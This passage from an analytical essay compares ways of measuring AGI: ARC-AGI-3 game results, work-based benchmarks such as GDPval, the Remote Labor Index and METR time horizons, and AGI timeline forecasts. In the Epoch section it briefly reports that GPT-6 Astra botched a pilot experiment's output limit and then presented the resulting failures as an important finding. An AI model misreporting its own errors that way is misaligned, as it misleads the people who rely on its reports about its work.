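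A forum critic who writes as momom2 argues that these choices guarantee high human scores and penalize any AI that falls below them, making the result nearly pass-or-fail. The complaint about selection is justified, and a score of 1% exaggerated how far models were behind a typical person. But the formula does give partial credit, since a system that takes 50% more actions than the baseline still earns 44%. The selection also makes a high score more impressive, because a system that scores 100% has done better than most of the people who played.

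### What went wrong in the spring

In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize examined 160 recordings of the two models' play to find out why.

The most common mistake was to notice what an action did without working out what it was for. In a painting game, Opus had found by its fourth move that one key turned a container, and by its sixth that another key poured or dipped paint, but it never combined the two actions to copy the target pattern. The models also mistook the games for ones in their training data. GPT-5.5 treated one game as Breakout, the arcade game with a bat and a ball, and wasted moves on ideas that only made sense in Breakout.

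Sometimes a model won a level with a wrong idea of how the game worked. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The error didn't matter until the next level, which required the player to push things and match shapes. Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

ARC Prize found that Opus tended to settle on a theory too soon, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea among several others and committed to none. GPT-5.5 may have failed to commit partly because the official harness discarded OpenAI models' private reasoning after every move. No leading model had got past the first level of the painting game under the official conditions. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning, it completed all six levels.

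### From under 1% to 100%

Scores rose quickly over the summer. Alberto reports that Claude Opus 4.8 held the record at 1.5% before GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. He expected models to master the test by the end of the year, but they took less than two months. The table combines official results with the Standard-harness scores that Faisal reports for the later models. The Provider Adapter harness carries a model's private reasoning over from one move to the next.

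| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness or earlier official one | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Astra did what the spring models had failed to do. ARC Prize found that it turned each game into a compact set of rules, using its own algebra-like shorthand to record where objects were, what the controls did and what it planned to do next. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and averaged 51.7% fewer actions per level.

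ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected a gap in efficiency to remain even after models could finish the games. Models mainly have difficulty understanding how a game works, and they tend either to succeed at this or to fail.

A learner can use up more than actions, but the score doesn't count thinking, so a model may reason at any length between two moves. Astra's best run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried. The score also doesn't count what Astra had learned before the test.

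### Does skill at the games carry over?

Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that when ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet said any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI. ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone, but said mastering the test was not "proof of achieving AGI". The test's games are small, with definite goals and rules that never change at random, whereas most real work is messier.

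ARC Prize had presented its human study as evidence that AGI did not yet exist, and it did not change its verdict when a model overtook the people in the study. Its position is consistent, although it might look like a change of standard. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire *any* skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Failing to learn simple games is therefore enough to rule out AGI, but learning them does not establish it, because they test only one kind of skill.

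The earlier tests give good reason for this caution. In ARC Prize's results list for November 2026, Thinking Machines' model Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, 81.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and 2.55% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. The harness may account for part of the drop, but hardly all of it. Someone who took the puzzle scores as a general measure of learning would have badly overestimated how well the model could learn a game.

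Witness, a private benchmark that the researcher Guanghan Ning built from other interactive puzzle games, offers a more direct check. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and only tied with Claude Fable 5, which it had clearly beaten on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle built from common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

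A player who knows the rules before the first move did not learn them by playing. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on games of this type, although Witness cannot show what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize instead attributes Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning. Both explanations could be partly true. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, as OpenAI did with Astra. There seems to be no comparable Witness result for Astra.

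The games may also test perception as much as learning. A model receives each picture as a grid of numbers, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines the results. The ARC Prize Foundation disagrees, arguing that Opus 4.6 could not have scored 97.1% on one game with the Duke harness if it had been unable to read the grid, though this settles the question only for that game.

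Goldfeder and colleagues' claim that learning is easy to assess now looks too optimistic. Speed of learning is informative only if the task is new to the learner, and whether it is new depends on training data that companies rarely disclose. Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest on the ARC-AGI-3 games with a system that could run offline and scored 72.56%. Contest entrants can build systems especially for such games, which is why ARC Prize keeps specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a commercial model was also specially prepared.

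### Invention and the artificial scientist

Some researchers would set a much harder learning task. In a short 2025 overview of the field, Michael Timothy Bennett treats intelligence as adaptation and AGI as an "artificial scientist". A scientist has to decide what is worth finding out, design the experiments and work out cause and effect from the results. In a game, the designer has already made sure that there is a solution.

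This is a stricter standard than the well-educated adult, since most educated people have never made a scientific discovery. AI systems already do part of this work. The mathematician Levent Alpöge worked with Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. According to Faisal, ARC Prize takes this proof and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof as signs that leading models can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally. ARC Prize's next test, ARC-AGI-4, will focus on the "invention gap", its term for tasks that require new ideas and not just the use of known ones. It hopes to release the test in the first quarter of 2027.

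### The same ability under the AGI Score

The AGI Score gives little weight to on-the-spot learning. Induction and adaptation together are worth 5 points out of 100, and GPT-5 already had 2 of them, so perfect marks on both would have raised its score from 57% to 60%. On ARC-AGI-3, this kind of learning accounts for nearly all of the difference between the spring and autumn scores.

A system that had absorbed an enormous amount in training, but could neither work out a new rule nor remember anything afterwards, would lose those 5 points and the 10 for long-term memory storage, so it could still score 85%. A brilliant learner that had not yet been taught anything would score close to zero on general knowledge and mathematics.

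Five points is too little for the ability to learn new tasks, which separates a general system from a large collection of specialized tools. Still, ARC-AGI-3 would be a poor replacement for the AGI Score. People's successful attempts at its games took a median of about eight minutes, and the test doesn't measure what a player remembers the next day. It also involves no language or other people, both of which matter in most of what adults learn.

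A better test would last longer. Testers could invent a subject, such as a small language or the bookkeeping rules of an imaginary company, and use the same lessons to teach it to a system and a group of adults. They would record how much practice each learner needed, then test everyone again a week later on cases the lessons had not covered. They would need a new subject every time, so that no model had trained on it.

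## Would performance at paid work be a better measure?

Economic definitions of AGI measure a system by its performance at paid work. The best known is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

"Most" in this definition could refer to tasks, hours or wages. The charter does not exclude physical work, so a system that works only through a computer would have to reach a majority without doing any cooking, nursing or bricklaying. Unpaid work does not count, so childcare is included only when someone is paid to do it.

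The share of economically valuable work that a system can do also depends on prices, and automation makes work cheaper. Suppose a system takes over work worth £60 of every £100 in an economy, and competition then cuts the price of that work by 90%. If people go on buying the same things, the automated work is now worth £6 out of £46, or 13%. Within a few years, the system would go from outperforming people at most economically valuable work to outperforming them at only a small part of it, although its abilities had not changed. Anyone who uses the definition therefore needs to say which year's prices apply.

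### The $100 billion test

For several years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest investor, restricted Microsoft's rights to any technology OpenAI developed after reaching AGI, so the companies needed a way to tell when that had happened. According to press reports in December 2024, they had agreed that OpenAI would have reached AGI when it had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profit.

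Hendrycks and his co-authors object that narrow products such as the iPhone also earn billions. This objection defeats the profit test, because profit depends on prices, costs and competitors as well as ability. A company that gave an AGI away would never pass. The objection does not affect the charter's definition, which requires a system to outperform people at work, something an iPhone does not do.

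In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Six months later they dropped the AGI clause altogether, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* confirms. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Neither the licence nor the payments therefore depended on whether OpenAI's leaders were right when they said in September that AGI had arrived.

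A better argument for the economic view is that most people want to predict how well AI will do at work. An accountant deciding whether to retrain has little use for an AI's score on rhythm or maze puzzles. *A Definition of AGI* leaves economic measurement to others, and several groups have attempted it by testing AI on real or realistic work.

### GDPval

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, tests models on tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations in nine sectors of the economy. OpenAI designed the tasks with professionals who had an average of 14 years' experience, as Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* explains. One task is to write a report for a chief of police about buying new rifles. Expert graders compare the model's work with a person's, without knowing which is which, and decide which is better or whether they are equally good.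 A model exactly as good as the professionals would win as often as it lost.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to that in the first results. The win rate of OpenAI's models had risen from roughly 10% to 35% in a year. OpenAI has since built an internal successor, GDPval v2, from longer projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, which was two months older.

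Models that nearly matched professionals on GDPval did not come as close at the jobs themselves. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, the research firm SemiAnalysis objects that each GDPval task gives the model every detail it needs, whereas finding those details is a large part of the work in most jobs. In November 2026, SemiAnalysis released its own test, GDPx, which puts models in simulated workplaces for up to eight hours. In one assignment, they must search about 2,000 files on the purchase of a snack company. The best model scored 12% overall, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

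Artificial Analysis (2026) found something similar with AA-Briefcase, a test in which models sort through thousands of messy files and balance the demands of different people. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored highest but met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often a human analyst would meet every criterion. GDPval is clearer in this respect because it compares models' work with a professional's actual work, although it covers an easier part of the job.

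Expert judgement also has limits. SemiAnalysis reports that human experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time on one set of tasks, so a model that wins 52% of such comparisons is not clearly better than one that wins 49%.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests whole freelance projects instead of single assignments. The Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks works, developed it with the data company Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the researchers collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and kept 240. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Some very large projects raised the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

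The AI receives the client's brief and files. Human judges compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The percentage of projects that pass is the *automation rate*. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* lists architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps among the fields. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that AI judges overrated the work by a factor of two to three, so human judges are needed.

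| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figure comes from *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news article published by Welingelichte Kringen. It lists Claude Opus 5.5 second with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%. The leaderboard uses 230 of the projects, so each rate has a margin of error of about five or six points. Fable 5.2's lead is far too large to be chance, but the half-point difference between the next two models is well within the margin of error.

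Models do best at sound effects, logos, reports, and finding and organising data. They have most trouble when many files must fit together, as in a 3D model of a house that has to look right from every side. Programming projects often go wrong too, which is surprising given how well the same models do on programming benchmarks.

The 41% automation rate applies only to the projects tested, not to remote work as a whole. The researchers left out projects that involve talking to the client or need long-term evaluation, and they drew on only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. The rate also counts a $200 logo the same as an animation that costs thousands of dollars, so AI's share of the total pay could be quite different from its share of the projects.

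A system could match the average freelancer with an automation rate well below 100%. The researchers kept only projects that had a finished, professional result to compare with. If a second freelancer of equal skill did the same job, judges would probably prefer the first one's work nearly half the time. Testers could find the average freelancer's rate by paying a second group of freelancers to do the projects.

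### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can be before a model becomes likely to fail. It finds how long each task takes a skilled person, then gives the tasks to the model. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. The model may take much less time than a person, so a horizon of five hours does not mean that it worked for five hours.

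To find the horizon, METR fits an S-shaped *logistic curve* to the model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β* × log₂(*h* / *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is the steepness of the curve. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 1/2. The formula uses the logarithm of time because the step from one minute to two probably matters about as much as the step from one hour to two.

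METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of almost 11, or about 3.4 halvings. At 80% success, *β* × log₂(*h* / *t*) must equal ln 4, or 1.39, so *β* is 1.39 / 3.4, or about 0.41. The same curve then gives the length of task at any other success rate:

| Chance of success | Length of task for a person |
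|---|---|
| 28% | 24 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | about 7 minutes |
| 99% | about 7 seconds |

The last row extrapolates the curve too far to be a real measurement, but it shows how quickly the horizon shrinks when an employer wants reliable work. The two published horizons are far apart because the curve is shallow. With a *β* of 2, the 80% horizon would have been about three hours. A shallow curve means a task's length is a fairly poor guide to whether a model will fail at it. The model fails at some ten-minute tasks and succeeds at some that take a person all day, as one would expect from a jagged system.

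The best models of late 2026 can often complete software tasks that take a person a day or more, but this doesn't show that they can do the same with ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. Tests like METR's favour clear-cut problems because a computer has to be able to mark the results right or wrong. Naam adds that METR understands this limitation and is working on it.

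Data from inside OpenAI support him. The company estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a 50% horizon of around two or three hours, less than METR had measured for Opus 4.5 almost a year earlier. The comparison is rough, since staff choose which tasks to hand over and nobody ran Opus 4.5 on the same ones. But the kind of task matters as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

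### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tried to automate its own work. Its staff have an advantage over most testers because they already know what they would accept from a colleague. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe marking each piece of work by hand against a list of what they would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely leave the task to the model. In the first round, published in October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

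*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard for employees on any task in the November round. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models did meet Epoch's lower standard for contractors, though only on one task, analysing a data centre.

A score of 65% is still a failure, because someone has to find and correct the other 35%. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all ten only about 1% of the time. At 82%, that rises to about 14%. The missing items also tend to be the hard ones. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

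GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number, so an employer who relied on it would not have expected the 17-point gap in November. Other tests of work put the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam and passed more than twice as many assignments on Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark. OpenAI chose these results for a product launch, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Fable's score on Agents' Last Exam covers only 113 of the test's 122 tasks. Still, the best model for a law firm is probably not the best for a research group, and jagged profiles remain a problem when work replaces cognitive tests as the measure.

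Epoch's headline result, that no model met the standard on any task, also depends on which tasks were kept in the test. Hong and her colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers remove each task that a model masters, the headline result will stay the same until no tasks are left, so the removed tasks are evidence of progress along with the scores.

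### How the two standards come apart

A system could do a great deal of paid work while failing the well-educated-adult test. Long-term memory storage counts for ten points of the AGI Score but hardly matters for an RLI project, which comes with its own brief and files and must be finished by the AI within 24 hours. A company could give each project to a new copy of a model that will remember nothing the next day. Those copies could also know far more about tax or contract law than an educated adult, but the AGI Score gives no credit for such specialised knowledge. If enough of the economy's work consisted of self-contained projects, a system with no lasting memory and no ability to judge music might meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

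A system that scored 100% on all ten abilities would still perform worse at first than experienced workers in most occupations, much like an exceptionally able graduate on the first day of a job. But it could learn, so its disadvantage might last only months, whereas a system without long-term storage would need someone to build a workaround for each new job.

GPT-5 had an AGI Score of 57%, measured against a well-educated adult, but completed only 1.7% of the RLI's freelance projects, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Hong and colleagues' article. The two percentages measure different things, so the gap between them has no exact meaning. Still, 57% would have been a badly wrong forecast of automation in 2025. The RLI is better evidence than the AGI Score about jobs, but worse evidence of generality, because developers could raise a model's automation rate by training it on logos and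 sound effects.

### What a completed assignment leaves out

Employers need work that is right nearly every time. Suppose an AI runs a company's weekly payroll correctly 90% of the time. Its chance of getting through a year without an error is 0.9⁵², or about 0.4%. At 99%, the chance is still only about 59%. Some benchmarks now repeat each task to measure this consistency. In a spreadsheet test, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK.

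ShellBench, a test of personal assistants, runs each task three times. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that GPT-6 Astra had the best score but succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. In one task that involved collecting a child from school, the agents failed to account for the pick-up 79.5% of the time, a mistake for which a human assistant would probably not get a second chance.

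Instructions at work are also incomplete, and a good professional notices what the client forgot to ask. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, includes a question from a woman who moved out of her flat in August 2024 and wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit. But a seller must have lived in the property for two of the five years before the sale, so she would lose the tax break if the sale was delayed past the end of August 2027. The agent did not mention that deadline, and an accountant who left it out would have served her badly. Surge AI sells training data to AI companies and benefits from showing such gaps, but the example is easy to check.

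None of these tests follows a worker for months, so they are poor measures of learning on the job. A new designer may need three rounds of corrections on her first chart and none on her tenth. In Epoch's October round, Fable 5.1 had many examples of the house style to work from but still produced a cluttered graphic, while Epoch's designer made a clean one. The model failed to pick up the style with the examples available, so the task did not test whether it could remember the style later. A test of learning on the job would give the model the same feedback as a new employee and compare their work again after several months.

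Physical work is missing too. GDPval covers mainly occupations in which people do at least 60% of their tasks on a computer, and the RLI excludes manual work. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* defines AGI itself as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. It concedes that this leaves out most jobs, where using a computer is one task among many. An estate agent writes descriptions of houses but also shows people round them, so a model that writes perfect descriptions saves her some time without replacing her.

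Even among computer tasks, testers have covered what is easy to grade much more thoroughly than the rest. They can check a program by running it, but they have no answer key for a nurse's judgement about a frightened patient. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks with official lists of what people do in 923 American occupations. Only 208 occupations had a task with at least five benchmark questions. Coverage reached 29 of the 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of the 89 for healthcare practitioners. Mercor sells benchmarks, so it has a commercial reason to point this out, but the imbalance is too large to dismiss.

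AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a way to test open-ended research. The researchers gave leading agents the questions behind two unpublished AI papers, along with six days to work and thousands of dollars to spend. The human authors of those papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after trying them on poor data, and they left more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers they were judging and may have preferred their own approach. But because the human papers were unpublished, the agents could not have trained on the results or looked them up.

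## Can the measured distance be turned into a date?

GPT-4, released in March 2023, has an AGI Score of 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, has a score of 57%. That is a rise of 30 points in 29 months, or about one point a month. At that rate, the remaining 43 points would take another 42 months, and a model would reach 100% in early 2029.

Fourati's average, which limits how far strong abilities can make up for weak ones, gives almost the same two profiles scores of 7% and 24%, a gain of 17 points in 29 months. At that rate, the remaining 76 points would take nearly 11 years, until the middle of 2036. Both calculations use the same two models, so the extra seven years come from the choice of average.

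A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so the fit is no evidence that progress is steady. Other assumptions are just as compatible with the published marks:

| Assumption | When the score reaches 100% |
|---|---|
| Straight line from 27% to 57% | early 2029 |
| The same, with each score wrong by 3 points in opposite directions | April 2028 or March 2030 |
| The same, without the 12 points GPT-5 gained for images and sound | May 2031 |
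| Straight line on Fourati's measure | mid-2036 |
| The same, with 0.01 in place of each zero instead of 0.000001 | early 2032 |
| S-shaped curve from 27% to 57% | never (95% in August 2030, 99% in October 2033) |
| A separate straight line for each ability | never (stops at 77% in late 2032) |

The S-shaped curve allows for the scale's upper limit. For a score *s*, it assumes that the odds, *s* / (1 − *s*), grow by a fixed percentage each month, here about 4.5%. The score then rises more slowly as it nears the top, as often happens on tests when only the hardest questions are left.

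Scores also rise unevenly. GPT-5 gained many of its points from images and sound, which developers can add to a model only once. A model that cut its hallucination rate from 6% to 4% could gain four points in a single release, as many as the average trend adds in four months. On Fourati's measure, if a model otherwise like GPT-5 earned 3 of the 10 marks for long-term memory storage, the gain would equal more than four years of progress on the earlier trend, compared with three months on the AGI Score.

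Storage is the hardest ability to extrapolate, because it scored zero both times. Retrieval and speed did not improve either. If each ability's score kept changing at its own past rate, the other seven would reach full marks by late 2032 and the total would never rise above 77%. That forecast is no more believable than the forecast of 2029, but it shows that the rise in the total doesn't indicate when storage will improve.

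### The authors' one-year forecast

In October 2025, *A Definition of AGI* listed five unsolved problems: abstract reasoning, an intuitive grasp of physics, memory for places, hallucination and continual learning. Hendrycks and his co-authors concluded that these problems made a score of 100% unlikely in the next year.

That year is over, and the forecast was almost certainly right. Nobody can confirm it directly, because nobody has published a full score for a newer model. But a single missing mark would make the forecast true, and the models of spring 2026 still had clear gaps in long-term memory and clock reading. AI companies did make great progress on one of the five problems, abstract reasoning, at least as the ARC-AGI tests measure it.

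The forecast was too safe to be very informative. "Unlikely" could mean a 5% chance or a 40% chance, and few graduates would score 100% themselves. A prediction that some model would pass 75%, or earn any marks for storage, would have been a better test. Graders could still score Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra in full, which would add a third point to the trend and show whether the storage score is still zero.

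### What forecasters count as AGI

Most published forecasts concern something other than the AGI Score. The forecasting website Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI, each with its own test. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* sets out the weaker one, which requires a single system to do the following:

- pass for a person in a conversation of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots
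- score at least 90% on a Winograd test, which checks whether a reader can tell what a word such as "it" refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten SAT exams
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

A typical college-educated person should find all the tasks in the Metaculus question easy, so its standard is close to that of a well-educated adult. The system must also be unified enough to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, so a collection of separate tools would not qualify. In the second half of 2026, the median forecast was 3 September 2027, with a 50% chance that the date would fall between September 2026 and November 2029. Earlier that year, the median was June 2028.

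The exam condition makes this date hard to interpret. Current models could probably do the mathematics, but a company that trains on much of the public web would struggle to show that its model had seen fewer than ten SAT exams. The date therefore depends partly on whether anyone chooses to build and test a system that meets the rules. If people disagree about the result, the question's author and two AI experts decide by majority vote. None of the four tasks directly tests what a system remembers a week later, though learning the game might require it to remember something for many hours.

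*How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* compares these criteria with those of the stronger question, which only need to be achievable by "at least some humans". The system must get through a two-hour conversation, with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose it as a machine. It must also control a robot that can assemble a detailed model car, and do well on two benchmarks, one of academic knowledge and one of programming. The median forecast is November 2030, with a 50% chance that the date falls between March 2028 and October 2036.

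The stronger question requires a robot to assemble a car, so a system could score 100% on the AGI Score and still fail that question. A system could also assemble the car and forget the whole job by the next day. The blog Forecasting AI Futures adds that a system that met all the criteria might still be unable to replace workers.

Even forecasts with identical criteria can give different headline dates. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* is a small prediction market that copies the stronger question and shows an expected date of 2036. An expected date is an average, so a small chance of a very late arrival makes it later by much more than it would a median.

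These forecasts have also been unstable. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the median for the stronger question moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year. At the time, forecasters expected a system to pass the weaker test in 2026. They now expect that about a year later, even though AI has improved greatly, which suggests that much of the remaining uncertainty is about the question's rules.

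### Every task or every job?

Surveys of AI researchers show how much the forecast date depends on the wording of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports forecasts that 2,778 researchers made in 2023. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automated by 2116.

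The latest survey in the series has 1,580 respondents. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that the dates are 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. The two dates should be close together, because jobs consist of tasks, and machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every job. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the dates are 56 years apart, though they think differences in definitions and wording explain part of the gap. Perhaps people notice more obstacles when they picture a whole job than when they picture a single task.

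AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that people report the forecasts for tasks, which give the earlier date, far more widely than those for occupations. The organisation, which runs the surveys, proposes combining the two sets of forecasts into one estimate.

The predicted date for tasks has moved earlier with each survey. It was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest one. But the researchers gave those latest answers in December 2024, before GPT-5 existed, and AI Impacts did not publish them until September 2026. Only about 10% of those invited replied, and the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found people to invite.

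The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports more recent forecasts, from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as they do. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting events, gave 2047.

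The 2050 date assumes that AGI will arrive this century, and on these figures there is a 20% chance that it won't. If it does, it has a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, so the overall chance by then is half of 80%, or 40%. The overall chance does not reach 50% until some time in the late 2050s.

The panel's record on a shorter-term forecast suggests these dates may be too late. The median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon on software tasks would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos.

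This was part of a pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and experts also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Advances they expected within six months usually took between six and 18 months. Mistakes about next year's benchmarks are a reason to give the panel's later dates less weight, though they don't show that 2050 is wrong.

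### The AI Futures Project's update

The most prominent recent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a small research group. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of rapid AI progress, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI. They later added a note explaining that their median estimates were somewhat later. A forecaster can think 2027 more likely than any other year and still believe that AGI will probably arrive after it.

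The group has revised its dates several times since. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported only a slight change.

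One reason they gave for relying less on time horizons is that it is unclear how long a model's horizon would have to be before it could replace programmers, or whether any finite length would be enough. Although time horizons have no agreed endpoint, they provide a much better record of past progress than the AGI Score. The AGI Score has a definite endpoint at 100%, but two scores are too few to establish a trend.

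Three months later the forecasts changed sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. A company would rather rely on such a system alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Until then, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast in the group, with a 50% chance before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

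A Superhuman AI Researcher and a system that beats top experts at virtually everything are both different milestones from matching a well-educated adult. The first, like recursive AI, could arrive before any system scores 100% on the AGI Score. The second is harder than matching an educated adult, so a system that reached it would probably score close to 100%.

| Forecast | What the AI must do | Year with a 50% chance |
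|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | replace the best human AI researchers | 2027 |
| Metaculus, weaker question | pass four tests that a typical graduate finds easy | 2027 |
| Metaculus, stronger question | pass harder tests, including one with a robot | 2030 |
| Researchers' survey, tasks | do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | outperform most professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
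| Researchers' survey, occupations | be able to do every job | 2098 |

The main reason for the November update was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November 2026.

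They then estimated the date in several ways. One extends the recent improvement in "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments, and gives July or September 2027. Another extends Anthropic's figures for how much of its work AI does, and gives late 2027. A third uses employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, and gives mid-2028. The group's full model, when restricted to futures that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027.

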